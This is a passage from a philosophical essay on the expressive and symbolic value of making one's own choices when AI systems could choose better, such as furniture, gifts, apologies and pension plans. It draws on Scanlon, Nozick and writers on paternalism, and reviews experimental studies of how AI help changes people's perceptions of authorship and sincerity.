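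That also helps answer the objection that an AI may reflect Joan's taste more accurately than her own clumsy choice would. It may well do so, just as a good painter's portrait of Joan could look far more like her than her own self-portrait. If she wants a likeness, she should hire the painter. But the painter's portrait would not be a self-portrait, and whether she should mind depends on what she wanted the picture for.

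The accuracy objection also assumes that Joan has a settled taste for the AI to reflect. In *Must Expression Be Instrumental?*, Bäckström (2021) questions a similar assumption in Mitchell Green's theory that expressions are signals designed to convey states of mind. Green discusses a scene from George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch* in which Rosamond Vincy responds to her mother by turning her neck in a way that means "perfect obstinacy". Bäckström imagines that Rosamond's obstinacy was not quite clear even to her until she made the gesture, and that it took shape as she expressed it. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) makes the related point that creative work can help people discover who they are as well as express it.

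If taste sometimes works like this, Joan may have no definite taste in sofas until she has sat on a few and argued with herself about them. The AI could perhaps predict the taste she would develop, but she would not have it without going through that process. This is only a partial answer, since people also form tastes by living with things they did not choose.

One objection is that expression is itself an outcome. A sofa Joan chose is a different result from one the AI chose, even if both are the same model and colour. So if she wants to have chosen her sofa, the AI's pick was not really the better option, and she loses nothing that a proper assessment of the outcome would leave out. Defenders of the argument can accept this, because an AI that chooses for Joan still can't give her a sofa she chose herself. To serve this aim, the AI would sometimes have to tell her to go and look for herself.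 The objection does rule out the idea that expression is too lofty to weigh against comfort and price.

### Nozick's symbolic utility

If expression is part of the outcome, decision theory ought to be able to count it. Robert Nozick tried to include something that sounds similar, "symbolic utility", in his lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) and the book that grew out of them, *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). In the lectures, he starts from the standard view that an action gets its value from what it will or may cause, and adds that it can also get value from what it stands for. To a compulsive handwasher, washing stands for being free of guilt, so he treats it as equally valuable. Nozick does not think that all such behaviour is irrational, and one of his better examples is a romantic gesture.

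Symbolic utility differs from Scanlon's symbolic value, which concerns whether people regard someone as competent, and from representative value. When a president lays a wreath on a war memorial, the act stands for a nation's gratitude, even if an aide chose the wreath and the president never looked at it. An AI could choose the wreath without any loss of symbolic utility. If Joan chose a doorstop with great care, it would reflect her taste without standing for anything.

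Symbolic utility and representative value can also differ when people object to AI on principle. According to Nozick, someone who adopts the principle "never eat snacks between meals" makes each snack stand for all the others, so that the harm of a lifetime's snacking attaches to the one in front of her. Similarly, someone whose principle was "I make my own decisions" might refuse to let an AI pick her phone tariff because to her it would stand for letting an AI run her life. Choosing the tariff herself could then have a lot of symbolic utility, but it would still have almost no representative value, since a phone tariff reveals so little about anyone.

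Symbolic and representative value also differ under uncertainty. Nozick argues that a half chance of reaching a goal need not have half the symbolic utility of reaching it, and may not symbolise the goal at all. So symbolic utility needs a separate place in decision theory and can't simply go into an expected-value formula. Representative value seems easier to include in one. If a coin toss will settle whether the husband or his AI picks the present, he has a half chance of giving a present he chose, and he can reasonably count half the value of doing so. He could therefore include it in a calculation like the one about Joan's pension.

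Nozick mentions a variant closer to Scanlon's view, in which the symbolic connection lets an action express an attitude, and the value lies in expressing it. But this still requires the action to stand for something, whereas the blue bowl can show that the husband remembered Lisbon without symbolizing anything.

### When the AI does only part of the work

People often share a decision with an AI, so premise 3 is rarely simply true or false. Cao argues that whether a work is someone's own depends on whether their judgment and reasons shaped it. The amount of manual work they did, who had the initial idea and who made the final selection don't settle the question. Cao proposes four conditions: the person's reasons can form and change as the work goes on; they evaluate those changes instead of just absorbing whatever the system suggests; the changes affect what happens next; and they can reject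 the system's direction and start one that it did not offer. Cao intends these conditions for creative work and does not regard them as sufficient for authorship, but they also apply to decisions about furnishing a living room.

The easiest case is an AI that could intervene but never needs to. Suppose Joan picks her own sofa, and the AI would have stopped her if she had ordered one too wide for the door. *Responsibility and Self-Expression* (Fischer, 1999) describes a voter, Jones, who decides to vote for Gore, unaware that a device in his brain would have made him do so if he had been about to choose Bush. The device never intervenes, so Fischer holds Jones responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted differently. On Fischer's view, people value such behaviour as a kind of self-expression, not for the difference it makes to the world. Joan's choice therefore still fully expresses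 her taste if the AI never has to step in.

If the AI narrows four thousand sofas to three and Joan picks one, she contributes less to the choice than she may feel she does. The AI's part amounts to halving the options more than ten times, and hers to halving them fewer than two times. But counting halvings can understate her part, because most of the discarded sofas may have been too big, too expensive or too ugly for almost anyone, so rejecting them didn't depend on her particular taste. Her pick could reveal a good deal about her if the last three are red velvet, grey linen and cracked leather, but it reveals very little if they are three shades of grey.

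She might instead let the AI furnish the whole room and then edit it, replacing the lamps and sending back the rug. The new lamps express her taste, and so to some extent does a chair she considered replacing but kept, though not a chair she never noticed. If the AI also rethinks the curtains because she rejected the rug, her judgment has shaped more of the room than the pieces she changed herself. But Cao warns that generative systems often drift back to their default style after the user has rejected it.

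A choice expresses a person less when she only approves of it afterwards. Suppose Joan comes home to a finished room and loves it. Her reasons for loving it had no effect on how it turned out, and Cao's conditions exclude reasons that merely rationalise a result. If the idle device in Fischer's example plays no part in Jones's vote, then a veto that Joan never thinks of using plays no part in the choice of furniture, even if she would have sent back anything she disliked. Her approval counts for more if she looks at each piece and considers returning it. Over a longer period, approval can count for a lot. A woman raised in a religion did not choose it, but if she has examined it as an adult and stayed, it is fair to call it her own.

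In another case, Joan writes the instructions. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025), which is about copyright, treats a prompt as an initial condition rather than a direct act of creation. The system is probabilistic, so a different random starting number can change an image in ways nobody foresaw. This is a fair point about short prompts, but film directors can't foresee everything their actors will do either, and someone who can't paint may still have exact ideas about what a picture should show. Cao therefore distinguishes handing over the execution of a work from handing over the judgment.

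A rough test would be to give the AI the same instructions ten times. If Joan writes only "cosy, blue, under £3,000", the ten rooms will have little in common beyond being cosy, blue and affordable, and those are the features she can claim as her own. If she writes five pages about how she spends her evenings and why she hates overhead lights, the rooms should share much more. We would also have to compare them with other customers' rooms, since a feature that appears in everyone's room is the AI's default style, not hers.

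### Where expression matters

Representative value is weak when a person's traits hardly affect a decision, or when nobody has reason to care whether the result came from her. A choice between two near-identical antibiotics meets both conditions. Joan's choice of phone tariff might reflect how she weighs price against data, but an AI can match her priorities, and it is hard to see why she should want the choice to come from her own research. Choosing furniture is somewhere in the middle, and people reasonably differ about it.

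Choosing for oneself matters a great deal with gifts, because much of the point may be that the giver thought about the recipient. Vows are a more extreme case. An AI may write better wedding vows than the groom, and he can adopt its words as he might adopt the prayer book's. But if the AI also decided that he should marry and said "I do" for him, he would not have made a vow at all, so the AI could not have done it better.

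Choosing a career can also change the person who makes the choice. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between staying with his mother and joining the fight against the Nazis. If the student deliberates and decides to fight, he remakes himself in the process, whereas a coin flip could send him to the same army without changing him in that way.

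But people also live out a career every day for decades. A doctor whose parents pushed her into medicine may express herself fully in how she treats her patients, even though she never really chose the job. So any single choice of career matters a little less than it seems, and the choices that follow matter more. Joan could let an AI pick her first job and still live a life that expresses her. I find it much harder to see how she could if the AI also decided how she did the job, when she left it and whom she saw in the evenings.

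What people say they would delegate to an AI only partly fits this idea. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated one task from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while creative work averaged 1.93 and mental health and emotional support 1.51. The low score for creative work fits the idea that people want their work to express them. The high score for communication does not, though it may depend on the kind of message. When people described the help they wanted, 77% of answers about scheduling appointments had the AI carry out the task itself, while 92% of answers about emotional distress had it assist or work alongside them.

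People who worried more that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling also wanted slightly less of it. Each step up the five-point scale of worry went with a drop of about 0.08 points in the amount they wanted to hand over, while each step up in trust in the AI went with a rise of 0.47. Wheeler and colleagues found no association between the amount people wanted to hand over and how far a task's results affected a person's "long-term well-being or identity". This may not count against representative value, because the question combined well-being with identity, and a blood-pressure drug can greatly affect someone's well-being without expressing anything about her.

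## Experiments on AI help and self-expression

An apology may express its sender only when the remorse and the thinking behind it are the sender's own. If so, readers who learn that an AI helped write an apology should infer less about the sender from it. Psychologists can test this by showing two groups the same message and telling only one that an AI helped. Such experiments can't settle whether the message expresses the sender, since readers may be wrong, but they can show whether people care where the words came from as well as whether they fit.

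### An apology from John

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues asked people in the United States to imagine planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. People at a community meeting then harshly criticise the plan, and John sends a text. In one version, the unpopular parts were John's suggestions and he apologises; in the other, they were the participant's and he blames the participant. Half of each group also saw a label indicating that AI had helped write parts of the message.

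The first study had 119 participants, about 30 for each combination. They rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers calculated a "signal-validity score" by dividing the warm person's rating by the sum of the two ratings. For example, ratings of 6 for the warm person and 2 for the cold person give a score of 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0.5 means that both kinds of person were rated equally likely to send the message, so it doesn't help to tell which kind John is. Higher scores suggest warmth, and lower scores suggest coldness.

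With the label, the average for the apology fell from 0.75 to 0.50, and the average for the blame rose from 0.39 to 0.50. The fall was statistically significant, but the rise was not (p = 0.21).

AI help makes an apology less impressive, perhaps because readers think worse of anybody who uses AI for such a thing, or perhaps just because they learn less from the message. Both explanations predict the same result for apologies, but they predict opposite results for accusations. An accusation written with AI should make the writer look colder than one written without it if using AI itself seems cold, but less cold if readers only learn less from the message.

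A second, preregistered study tested this with 280 people. It added a thank-you message and a boast, and participants rated John's warmth directly on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

John's warmth rating fell by about a point when AI helped him say thank you or sorry. It didn't fall when AI helped him boast or accuse, and the small rises in those cases could easily be chance. This is strong evidence against a large general penalty for using AI, because those ratings were just above 4 and had plenty of room to fall.

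The evidence that AI help makes a cold message look less cold is weaker, since neither study found a significant rise in John's rating. That may be because the messages weren't very cold. The boast and the accusation left him near the middle of the scale, so even a label that made them completely uninformative would have raised his rating only a little. A small general penalty for using AI could also have cancelled out a small gain, so a crueller message would be a better test.

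Khadpe and colleagues also asked participants why John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons participants gave, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 were that he didn't care about the other person. So most participants seem to have thought that John had the feeling but couldn't phrase it. But they rated him as less competent when they saw the label (4.09 against 4.70).

ChatGPT had written all of John's messages, labelled or not, so the participants who found his unlabelled apology so warm were influenced by what they assumed about its origin. That is hard to reconcile with the view that readers care only about how well a message fits. It also suggests that by using AI openly, John loses one of his ways of showing that he is a decent man, more than his reputation for being one.

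The studies used imaginary scenarios, and nobody had to decide whether to forgive a real friend.

### Which messages, and who notices

The loss from using AI depends on the task. *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, from the University of Kent, describes six preregistered studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 British participants. Participants judged people who had used AI for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. For the personal tasks, they thought AI users were less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier than people who did the work themselves. This held even when the users finished the task themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. Participants were far less critical of using AI for code and schedules, as one would expect if few people want to express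 themselves through a schedule.

These results don't help decide between the two explanations of John's apology, though, because love letters, apologies and vows are all warm messages. A man whose love letter is merely less informative will also seem less caring than one who wrote his own.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 261 readers. When they learned that AI had written a text, they saw the writer as less caring, trustworthy, competent and likeable, especially in social and emotional writing. The size of the drop depended on how much the readers knew about AI and how much human effort they could see in the text. This fits the idea that work shared with an AI can express the person to varying degrees.

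Everyday messages are rarely labelled as written by AI or by a person. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) showed 647 Americans an email in one of four imaginary situations, such as a message from a colleague or from someone close. They told some participants that the sender had written it, others that AI had, and a third group that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. Participants thought much worse of the sender when they were told that AI had written the email. But those told nothing about AI had almost exactly the same impression of the sender as those told that the sender had written it, although 46% of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

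Zhu and Molnar compare this with how an uncertain reader ought to judge. Suppose a sender would score 6 if readers knew he wrote the email, and 4 if they knew AI did. A reader who thinks the two equally likely should give him 5. Readers who heard nothing about AI judged as if there were no chance that it wrote the email, and even those who heard that AI was a possibility scored senders too highly.

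So a husband who lets an AI write his anniversary card will probably get full credit for it, at least for now. He may have lost something else, but experiments on readers can't measure that. To learn about it, researchers have to ask people who make things.

### How makers see their own work

In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg asked 651 adults who used AI at least twice a week to recall two creative works, one made alone and one made with AI. Participants rated how authentic they had felt while making each, on a scale from 1 to 7. They came from three samples of 201 Americans, 250 Britons and another 200 Americans.

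Solo work was rated 6.14, 6.21 and 6.15 on average in the three samples, and AI-assisted work 4.95, 4.97 and 5.30. Dividing the average gap between a person's two ratings by how much that gap varied from person to person gives standardised gaps of 0.69, 0.88 and 0.53. Psychologists conventionally call effects of this size medium to large.

Participants in the first two samples also rated how much their creation expressed them, on items such as "This creation reflects who I am". This measure is closer to representative value than a rating of how authentic people felt during the work. Solo work scored 5.77 and 5.43, and AI-assisted work scored 4.45 and 4.15. People saw less of themselves in what they had made with AI, but the AI-assisted scores were still a little above the middle of the scale.

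Lower effort doesn't seem to explain why people felt less authentic with AI help, though people may value a thing less when they worked less hard on it. When the researchers adjusted for the British participants' own ratings of effort, gaps remained in authenticity, connection to the work, uniqueness, positive feelings and how much love people thought the work contained. The gaps in quality and intrinsic motivation disappeared. The gap in monetary value reversed, so for the same effort, AI-assisted work seemed to be worth more money. But a few questions about effort are a rough measure, and adjusting for them may not remove all of its influence.

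Carson and colleagues think love explains much of the authenticity gap. In the British sample, differences in how much love people saw in their two works accounted statistically for about 55% of it. The third study tried to change how much love people saw in their solo work by having them read and write about either the passion that goes into creative work or its duller side. This did not significantly change love or authenticity. The link is therefore still only a correlation, and people who say that a work contains love and that they felt authentic may be describing the same attachment in two ways.

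A more serious difficulty is that every comparison between solo and AI-assisted work relies on recall. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and, in the third study, the passage about love, but they did not assign anyone to make something with or without AI. People may keep AI away from the projects they care about most, in which case the gap would reflect their choice of projects rather than the effect of using AI. Differences in the type of work could also contribute to the gap. In the British sample, 59 people recalled a craft, hobby or DIY project that they had made alone, but only 25 recalled one made with AI.

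Among people who used AI, heavier reliance on it was only weakly correlated with feeling less authentic (−0.13). If AI itself caused the feeling, heavy users should have felt much less authentic than light users. Carson and colleagues read the weak correlation as a sign that almost any use of AI makes people feel less authentic, but it would also be weak if the choice of project mattered more than the AI.

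*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) avoids the problem of old memories, because its participants wrote gratitude letters and reflections during the study, while an AI suggested text. Those who accepted more suggestions felt less ownership and control of the writing (correlations from −0.24 to −0.43), though they also rated the experience more highly. But the participants chose how many suggestions to accept, so someone who had little to say to begin with may have accepted more and also felt that the letter was less her own.

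In PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous*, researchers describe five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined sending birthday cards, love letters and notes of appreciation. Participants felt guiltier about messages AI had written, which the researchers attributed to taking credit for somebody else's words. Because this guilt is about honesty, it shouldn't trouble a groom who openly reads his vows from the prayer book. The guilt may also be mild in practice. British participants in the study by Carson and colleagues rated theirs at 1.84 out of 7 for real work they had done with AI, and 1.41 for work they had done alone.

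### Gifts, and choosing as opposed to making

Writing a letter takes hundreds of small decisions, any of which might show something about the writer, while choosing a sofa takes Joan only one. Experiments on writing may therefore overstate what she would lose by letting an AI choose. Studies of gifts are a better guide, because the giver, like Joan, usually selects something that another person made.

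In *Gift giving in the age of AI*, Fu, Dose and Dimitriu (2024) ran five studies of gift givers. How close givers were to the recipient affected whether they used an AI tool to find a present. The researchers attribute this partly to how well givers thought the tool could match the recipient's preferences, which is an instrumental concern, and partly to what they expected the present to signal about the relationship, which is closer to a representative one. Givers thought conversational tools were better at matching preferences and used them more, especially for close friends. Revealing the giver's identity also increased the use of AI for close friends, but by lowering expectations of what the present had to signal.

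For an experiment in *Gift Giving with AI Assistant*, Ioku and Watamura (2026) recruited 567 people online and asked about presents for close friends and for "hi-bye" friends, whom one only greets in passing. People were more willing to use an AI's recommendation for a hi-bye friend. Recipients were less grateful when they knew that an AI had recommended the present than when they knew a human had recommended it, whether or not the giver was a close friend.

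This seems to support representative value, though the comparison is awkward because the idea came from someone other than the giver in both cases. If recipients minded only that the giver hadn't thought of the present unaided, a human adviser should have disappointed them just as much. So they must have minded something about AI in particular, or given credit for the effort of asking a person, such as phoning a wife's sister to find out what she wants. The experiment leaves open how the wife in Scanlon's example would compare an AI's excellent suggestion with her husband's own worse one.

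Researchers could test Joan's case directly and fairly easily by letting people choose a lamp from twenty, then giving half of them the lamp they chose and the other half a lamp that an AI had picked to suit them. After a month, everyone could say how much they liked the lamp and how well it reflected who they were. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, found that people making decisions disregarded AI advice and did worse because they cared how others would see them, but this finding is about image more than self-expression.

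Some consumer research uses "symbolic value" differently from Scanlon. Carson and colleagues cite work by Granulo and others from 2021, which found that people prefer human-made products most strongly when the products have high "symbolic value", meaning that they express something about the person. In Scanlon's terms, this is representative value. Readers who confuse the two could take a study of product preferences as evidence about the humiliation of having your mother choose your clothes, which involves symbolic value in Scanlon's sense.

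### When using AI looks like taking trouble

People sometimes take AI help as a sign that someone cares. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked an AI for advice about dealing with other people. Most said they would see it as a sign of effort if someone else did the same. One woman almost cried when she discovered that her mother had asked an AI how to talk to her, because her mother was working so hard to get closer to her. A few disagreed, including one who called it a shortcut in building a relationship with her.

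The favourable reactions are easy to explain if expression depends on what a person does. The interviews were mainly about getting advice from AI, and most interviewees preferred to find their own words afterwards. The mother consulted the AI because she wanted to understand her daughter, so doing this expressed her care about as well as reading a book on the subject would have. Still, everyone in the sample used AI in this way and had some reason to think well of it. Wan and Hwang note that they studied only senders, not recipients.

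Public accounts of AI in romantic messages are less favorable. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* draws on 131 posts, videos and articles, including 26 accounts from partners who received such messages. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but the message led to difficult conversations they needed to have, and she eventually decided it showed "he cared". Another learned that her husband had used it for every card he had given her and for every apology of the past several months. Negative reactions far outnumbered positive ones, but this doesn't show how common they are in general, because the researchers used search terms such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", which mostly turn up people with a grievance.

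### If everyone used AI

Nearly all these studies measure how people react while AI help is fairly new and somewhat suspect, and their reactions may soften. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested short stories with different labels and found that labeling a story AI-written made no difference on average to whether readers would recommend it. Readers who disliked AI preferred stories labeled as human-written, but those who felt very positive about AI did not. Recommending a story is different from judging its author, but the result suggests that part of the penalty comes from attitudes to AI, which can change.

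Familiarity with AI may not change these reactions much, however. Molnar reports in The Conversation that he and Zhu recruited more than 1,300 Americans for two experiments. People who used AI at least every other day penalised senders for it only slightly less than people who rarely or never used it. They were also no more likely to suspect that an unlabelled message came from an AI. Frequent and infrequent users may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how the same people would react after twenty years of receiving AI-written messages.

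Part of the effect may have little to do with attitudes. If anybody can get a moving apology in ten seconds, such an apology is poor evidence of remorse, however much people like AI. At present, readers' trust protects people who use AI secretly. If readers became as suspicious as the averaging model implies they should be, people who write their own messages would suffer too. If AI wrote half of all messages, then on the earlier scores of 6 and 4, a man who had worked hard on his own apology would be rated 5 instead of 6. He would have to show his remorse in some other way, perhaps by apologising in person.

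## Being trusted to choose

Losing a choice to an AI may damage people's reputation for being able to run their own lives, much as letting an AI write their apologies risks their reputation for caring. Suppose Joan's housing association buys an AI that furnishes flats and tells her she may no longer pick her own sofa. She likes the AI's sofa better than any she would have found, and she never thought of sofas as a way of expressing herself. She might still be furious that the association seems not to trust her to choose.

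### What a refusal conveys

Symbolic value depends on what other people expect. Where competent people normally choose for themselves, as in Scanlon's examples, refusing someone the choice implies that she isn't competent. But hotel guests don't choose the furniture in their rooms, and nobody sees this as a comment on their taste. Tenants of unfurnished flats do choose theirs, so if the association furnished only Joan's flat, she could reasonably ask what it thinks is wrong with her.

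In Walker's slightly broader account, refusing someone a choice can mark her as less competent or less important than others. A doctor who picks a treatment without asking the patient may think that she couldn't understand the options, or just that hearing her views isn't worth ten minutes of his time.

In either case, the message depends on how the doctor treats other people. If a hospital lets younger patients go home when it's risky but refuses to let an older woman with a failing memory do so, it implies that they can judge such risks and she can't. A doctor who refuses a patient a drug that doesn't work for his condition implies nothing of the kind, since nobody else with the condition would get it either. Walker thinks doctors should take particular care with people whose standing is already in doubt, such as teenagers, migrants and people whose abilities are declining. Even help can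 demean people if only some have to accept it. A bank would demean customers over 75 if it made only them consult its AI before moving money.

People can also send the message without meaning to. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, argues that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is wrong. On this account, an action is paternalistic if it gives someone a benefit and implies that the person acting knows better than she does what will benefit her. The action need not involve force or a bad motive. In one example, a father gives his adult daughter a business suit, sincerely expecting her to like it, although she has never wanted to work in an office. In another, a park ranger bans climbing on some rocks solely to protect the lichen. There have been some recent accidents on one of the ledges, so a climber might plausibly call the ban paternalistic.

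The suit is the better example. Cornell says that what an action expresses depends partly on what justifications are available for it, and once the ranger mentions the lichen, the climbers have little left to complain about. The daughter still has to wonder how her father sees her. His good intentions may partly excuse him, but Fox (2019) points out that well-meant interference often defeats its purpose because it can undermine the status of the person it was meant to help.

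The housing association could make the father's mistake with software. Suppose it sets the AI to choose for any tenant who returned more than five items last year, to save on deliveries. Nobody at the association has any opinion of Joan. But if most of the tenants who lose the choice are over 70, they will conclude that the association doesn't trust older people to choose. Telling them that software has no opinions either won't help much, because people wrote the rule and should have thought about how it would look.

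### Walker's patient and Scanlon's diner

Walker thinks only the opportunity to choose matters symbolically, so his view allows patients to hand over even grave decisions. In one of his examples, a patient discusses his treatment with his adult daughter, says he doesn't know what to do, and asks her to decide. She turns down active treatment, and the doctors follow her decision. Walker sees nothing wrong with this on symbolic grounds, even if the patient understood too little to hand over the decision autonomously. But the opportunity has to be genuine, so the doctors must have been willing to follow the patient's own choice even if they thought it foolish.

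On Scanlon's 2013 wording, by contrast, merely relying on others can show that someone lacks the status of a competent person "in [their] own eyes or those of others". So Walker's patient may lose something by asking his daughter.

Walker and Scanlon disagree less than they seem to, because they are answering different questions. Walker asks how doctors can wrong their patients, and a doctor doesn't wrong a patient by doing what the patient asks. Scanlon asks what people have reason to want, and a diner can have reason to order his own dinner even if his friend wouldn't wrong him by ordering it. So Walker's patient may have no complaint against anyone and still go home feeling less capable.

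But they do conflict over Walker's general claim that being the one who chooses doesn't matter symbolically. That seems true only where handing over a decision is weak evidence that someone couldn't have made it. A chief executive whose assistant books her hotels loses no standing, because everyone assumes she could book them herself. The diner who can't make sense of the menu loses standing if his friends guess why he wants help, and even if they don't, he knows the reason himself. Scanlon's wording is therefore the better general account, though Walker is right about clinics, where capable people routinely defer.

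The right to overrule her AI would therefore protect Joan from being insulted by her housing association or employer, but not from her own doubts. If she has let the AI manage her pension for ten years, she may no longer know whether she is more like the executive or the diner.

### If the AI outperforms everybody

The diner is embarrassed because he compares himself with his friends, which suggests that symbolic value might fade as AI improves. According to what can be called the equal-inferiority argument, refusing someone a choice insults her by implying that she is less competent than other people. If an AI chooses better than every human and takes over the choice from all of them, the refusal no longer implies this, so it insults no one.

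The literature on paternalism gives some support to the idea that a restriction is less demeaning when it applies to everyone. One of Scanlon's conditions for restricting people for their own good is that the case for the law should not treat any particular group as inferior. Cornell writes of general rules that "if we're all in it together, then no one is alienated". Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, holds that general legislation carries less risk of stigma because it discriminates less between people. A teenager in school uniform, for example, has no more say over his clothes than one whose mother dresses him, but he has no reason to feel humiliated in front of his classmates, because they are wearing the same blazer.

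People sometimes find a rule insulting even though it applies to everyone. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, recalls the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's complaint against luck egalitarians, who think, roughly, that society should make up for people's bad luck but not for their bad choices. Some of them favour compulsory social insurance to protect people from their own imprudence. Anderson objected that this amounts to telling citizens they are "too stupid to run their lives". Since the insurance would cover everybody, her complaint must be that it treats all citizens as falling below a standard that adults ought to meet, not that it ranks some below others. Similarly, a teacher who made every adult in an evening class ask permission to go to the toilet would insult all of them equally.

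A defender of the argument can reply that such standards depend on what people can do. Nobody feels incompetent because a calculator multiplies eight-digit numbers faster. If an AI were better than everyone at picking pensions, people would stop expecting a competent adult to do it well, and losing the choice would no longer suggest that anyone was incompetent. The evening class is different because adults obviously can decide when to go to the toilet.

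That seems right for pensions, but less so the more decisions the AI takes over. Cornell distinguishes limited claims of superiority from wholesale ones. A man can tell his friend that cakes are her great weakness and still treat her as an equal, but not if he corrects everything she does. A government that let an AI pick everybody's pension plan would be treating people as bad at one kind of calculation. If the AI also picked their jobs, homes and spouses, the government would be treating them as unfit to run their lives, and it would be little comfort to each of them that everyone else was treated the same way.

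The argument also leaves out the other half of Walker's message. An AI's record can show that Joan is bad at picking sofas, but not that her wish to pick one doesn't matter. A minister who took a choice away from everyone because he thought their wishes unimportant would insult them all, however good his AI was.

### Who still gets to choose

At best, the equal-inferiority argument works only when the AI takes over from everyone, which rarely happens at once. Suppose a company has an AI invest the pensions of its warehouse staff but lets managers keep choosing their own investments. If the AI outperforms the managers too, both groups are equally inferior to it, but only the warehouse staff have lost the choice. They then have a stronger complaint than if the managers were good investors, because superior skill can't explain the difference in treatment.

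Cornell gives a real example of a policy that critics took as an insult to one group. In 1996 the United States began to require many people on welfare to work. Hardly anybody minds when a government encourages work in general, for instance by subsidising job training. But many critics thought this requirement implied that poor people, particularly black people and unmarried mothers, were choosing not to work. Cornell holds that their objection makes sense but does not decide whether it was right.

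Gentler policies can have the same problem. Cornell suggests that giving disadvantaged parents information about choosing schools may be more objectionable than spending more money on each child in their area. The information implies that they choose badly, while the money implies only that they need more of it. By the same reasoning, a free AI adviser offered only to poor families could be more insulting than a compulsory one for everybody.

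Exemptions raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a law puts an AI in charge of everyone's pension but exempts anybody who passes an exam in finance. The exemption implies that everyone else is incompetent. If the AI also chooses better than the people who pass, being exempt will cost them money and give them little in return beyond recognition of their competence. Exempting people with more than £1 million might seem less insulting, because the reason would be that they can afford a bad pension, not that they are more skilled. But everyone else might fairly conclude that rich people get to choose because they matter more.

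An AI also has owners, and somebody has to decide what it should aim for and when people may overrule it. Those who decide may be no better than Joan at picking pensions, but they had a say in a second-order choice, about how other choices will be made, and she didn't. This is more serious than the problem of exemptions, because even if the AI chooses better than everyone and controls the owners' pensions too, some people are still in charge of others.

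Democracy provides a partial answer. Cornell points out that the voters and legislators who adopt a seat-belt law must wear seat belts too, and that citizens take turns being paternalistic towards one another. But he adds that otherwise reasonable paternalism may become objectionable when the political process is opaque and distant. A company that sets an AI's aims for millions of customers is more distant than most parliaments, since the customers have no vote. Turner says that governments must reassure people that "we can do better for you" does not conceal "we are better than you". A company could offer some reassurance by having the AI manage its directors' own pensions, but it would do more by giving customers a say in the AI's aims.

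Even if there are no exemptions and Joan voted for the law herself, her self-respect might suffer. Consider a retired bookkeeper who managed her family's money for forty years and now has to leave it to an AI. It may console her that her brothers have lost the job too if she was proud of being better at it than they were, but not if she was proud of managing the money itself. Grandmasters still take pride in their chess although computers beat all of them, but unlike her, they get to play their own moves. The bookkeeper has lost an activity she valued, which can hurt even if nobody has insulted her.

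### When choosing for oneself looks foolish

Customs might change so much that choosing for oneself becomes embarrassing. If nearly everyone lets an AI choose their pension, a colleague who insists on choosing his own may look stubborn and foolish. On Scanlon's account, we should expect this, because if people think a competent adult knows when to rely on a machine, someone who refuses to will seem less competent. Almog found that people sometimes ignored AI advice because they cared how others would see them. Under the new custom, the same concern would push them to follow the advice, perhaps even when they had good reason not to.

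Joan would then have a symbolic reason to let the AI choose, but she would still have a symbolic reason to want the option of refusing. If the law made her use the AI, nobody could credit her with the sense to use it.

She would also need protection from people who treated her refusal as proof that she shouldn't have the choice. Walker criticises doctors who offer patients a choice but will act on it only if they think the patient chose the right option or chose in the right way. An employer would do much the same if it let staff opt out of the AI only after convincing a panel that their reasons were good.

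Such a panel could easily mistake unusual aims for bad judgment. Scanlon notes that people may resent a paternalistic law because it treats them as less than fully competent when they merely value different things from the majority. A woman who accepts lower returns to keep her savings out of arms companies may be a good investor, and an AI that knew her aims would choose the same funds. She looks incompetent only to people who assume she wants as much money as possible.

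### A compulsory pension plan

Scanlon's four conditions for restricting people's freedom for their own good give a fairly clear way to assess a law requiring everyone to accept an AI's choice of pension plan.

The law is justified only if people who choose wrongly are likely to suffer a very serious loss. Joan would lose more than half of the benefit if she made a mistake. If she would lose only a tenth, there would be little case for the law, however good the AI was.

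The instrumental value of choosing must also be seriously undermined by the circumstances in which people would choose. It is less clear whether having the AI available makes a difference to this condition. Joan's choice is worth less when a better chooser is available, although she is no worse at choosing than before. If being worse than the AI were enough, a saver who was right 95% of the time could lose her choice to an AI that was right 99% of the time, which seems too easy. It makes more sense to require that people choose badly, not just worse than the AI. The government could also improve the circumstances in which people choose. Joan did nearly as well as the AI when the AI gave her a shortlist of two, and Sunstein's choice engines could put a warning in front of plans with high fees. If the law required such help, there would be much less reason to take the choice away.

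Scanlon also requires that people lose very little representative value. That is true of most choices between index funds, but less true of deciding whether to invest in tobacco or to retire at sixty on a smaller income. The law could leave those two decisions to Joan and have the AI find the plan that best fits what she decides.

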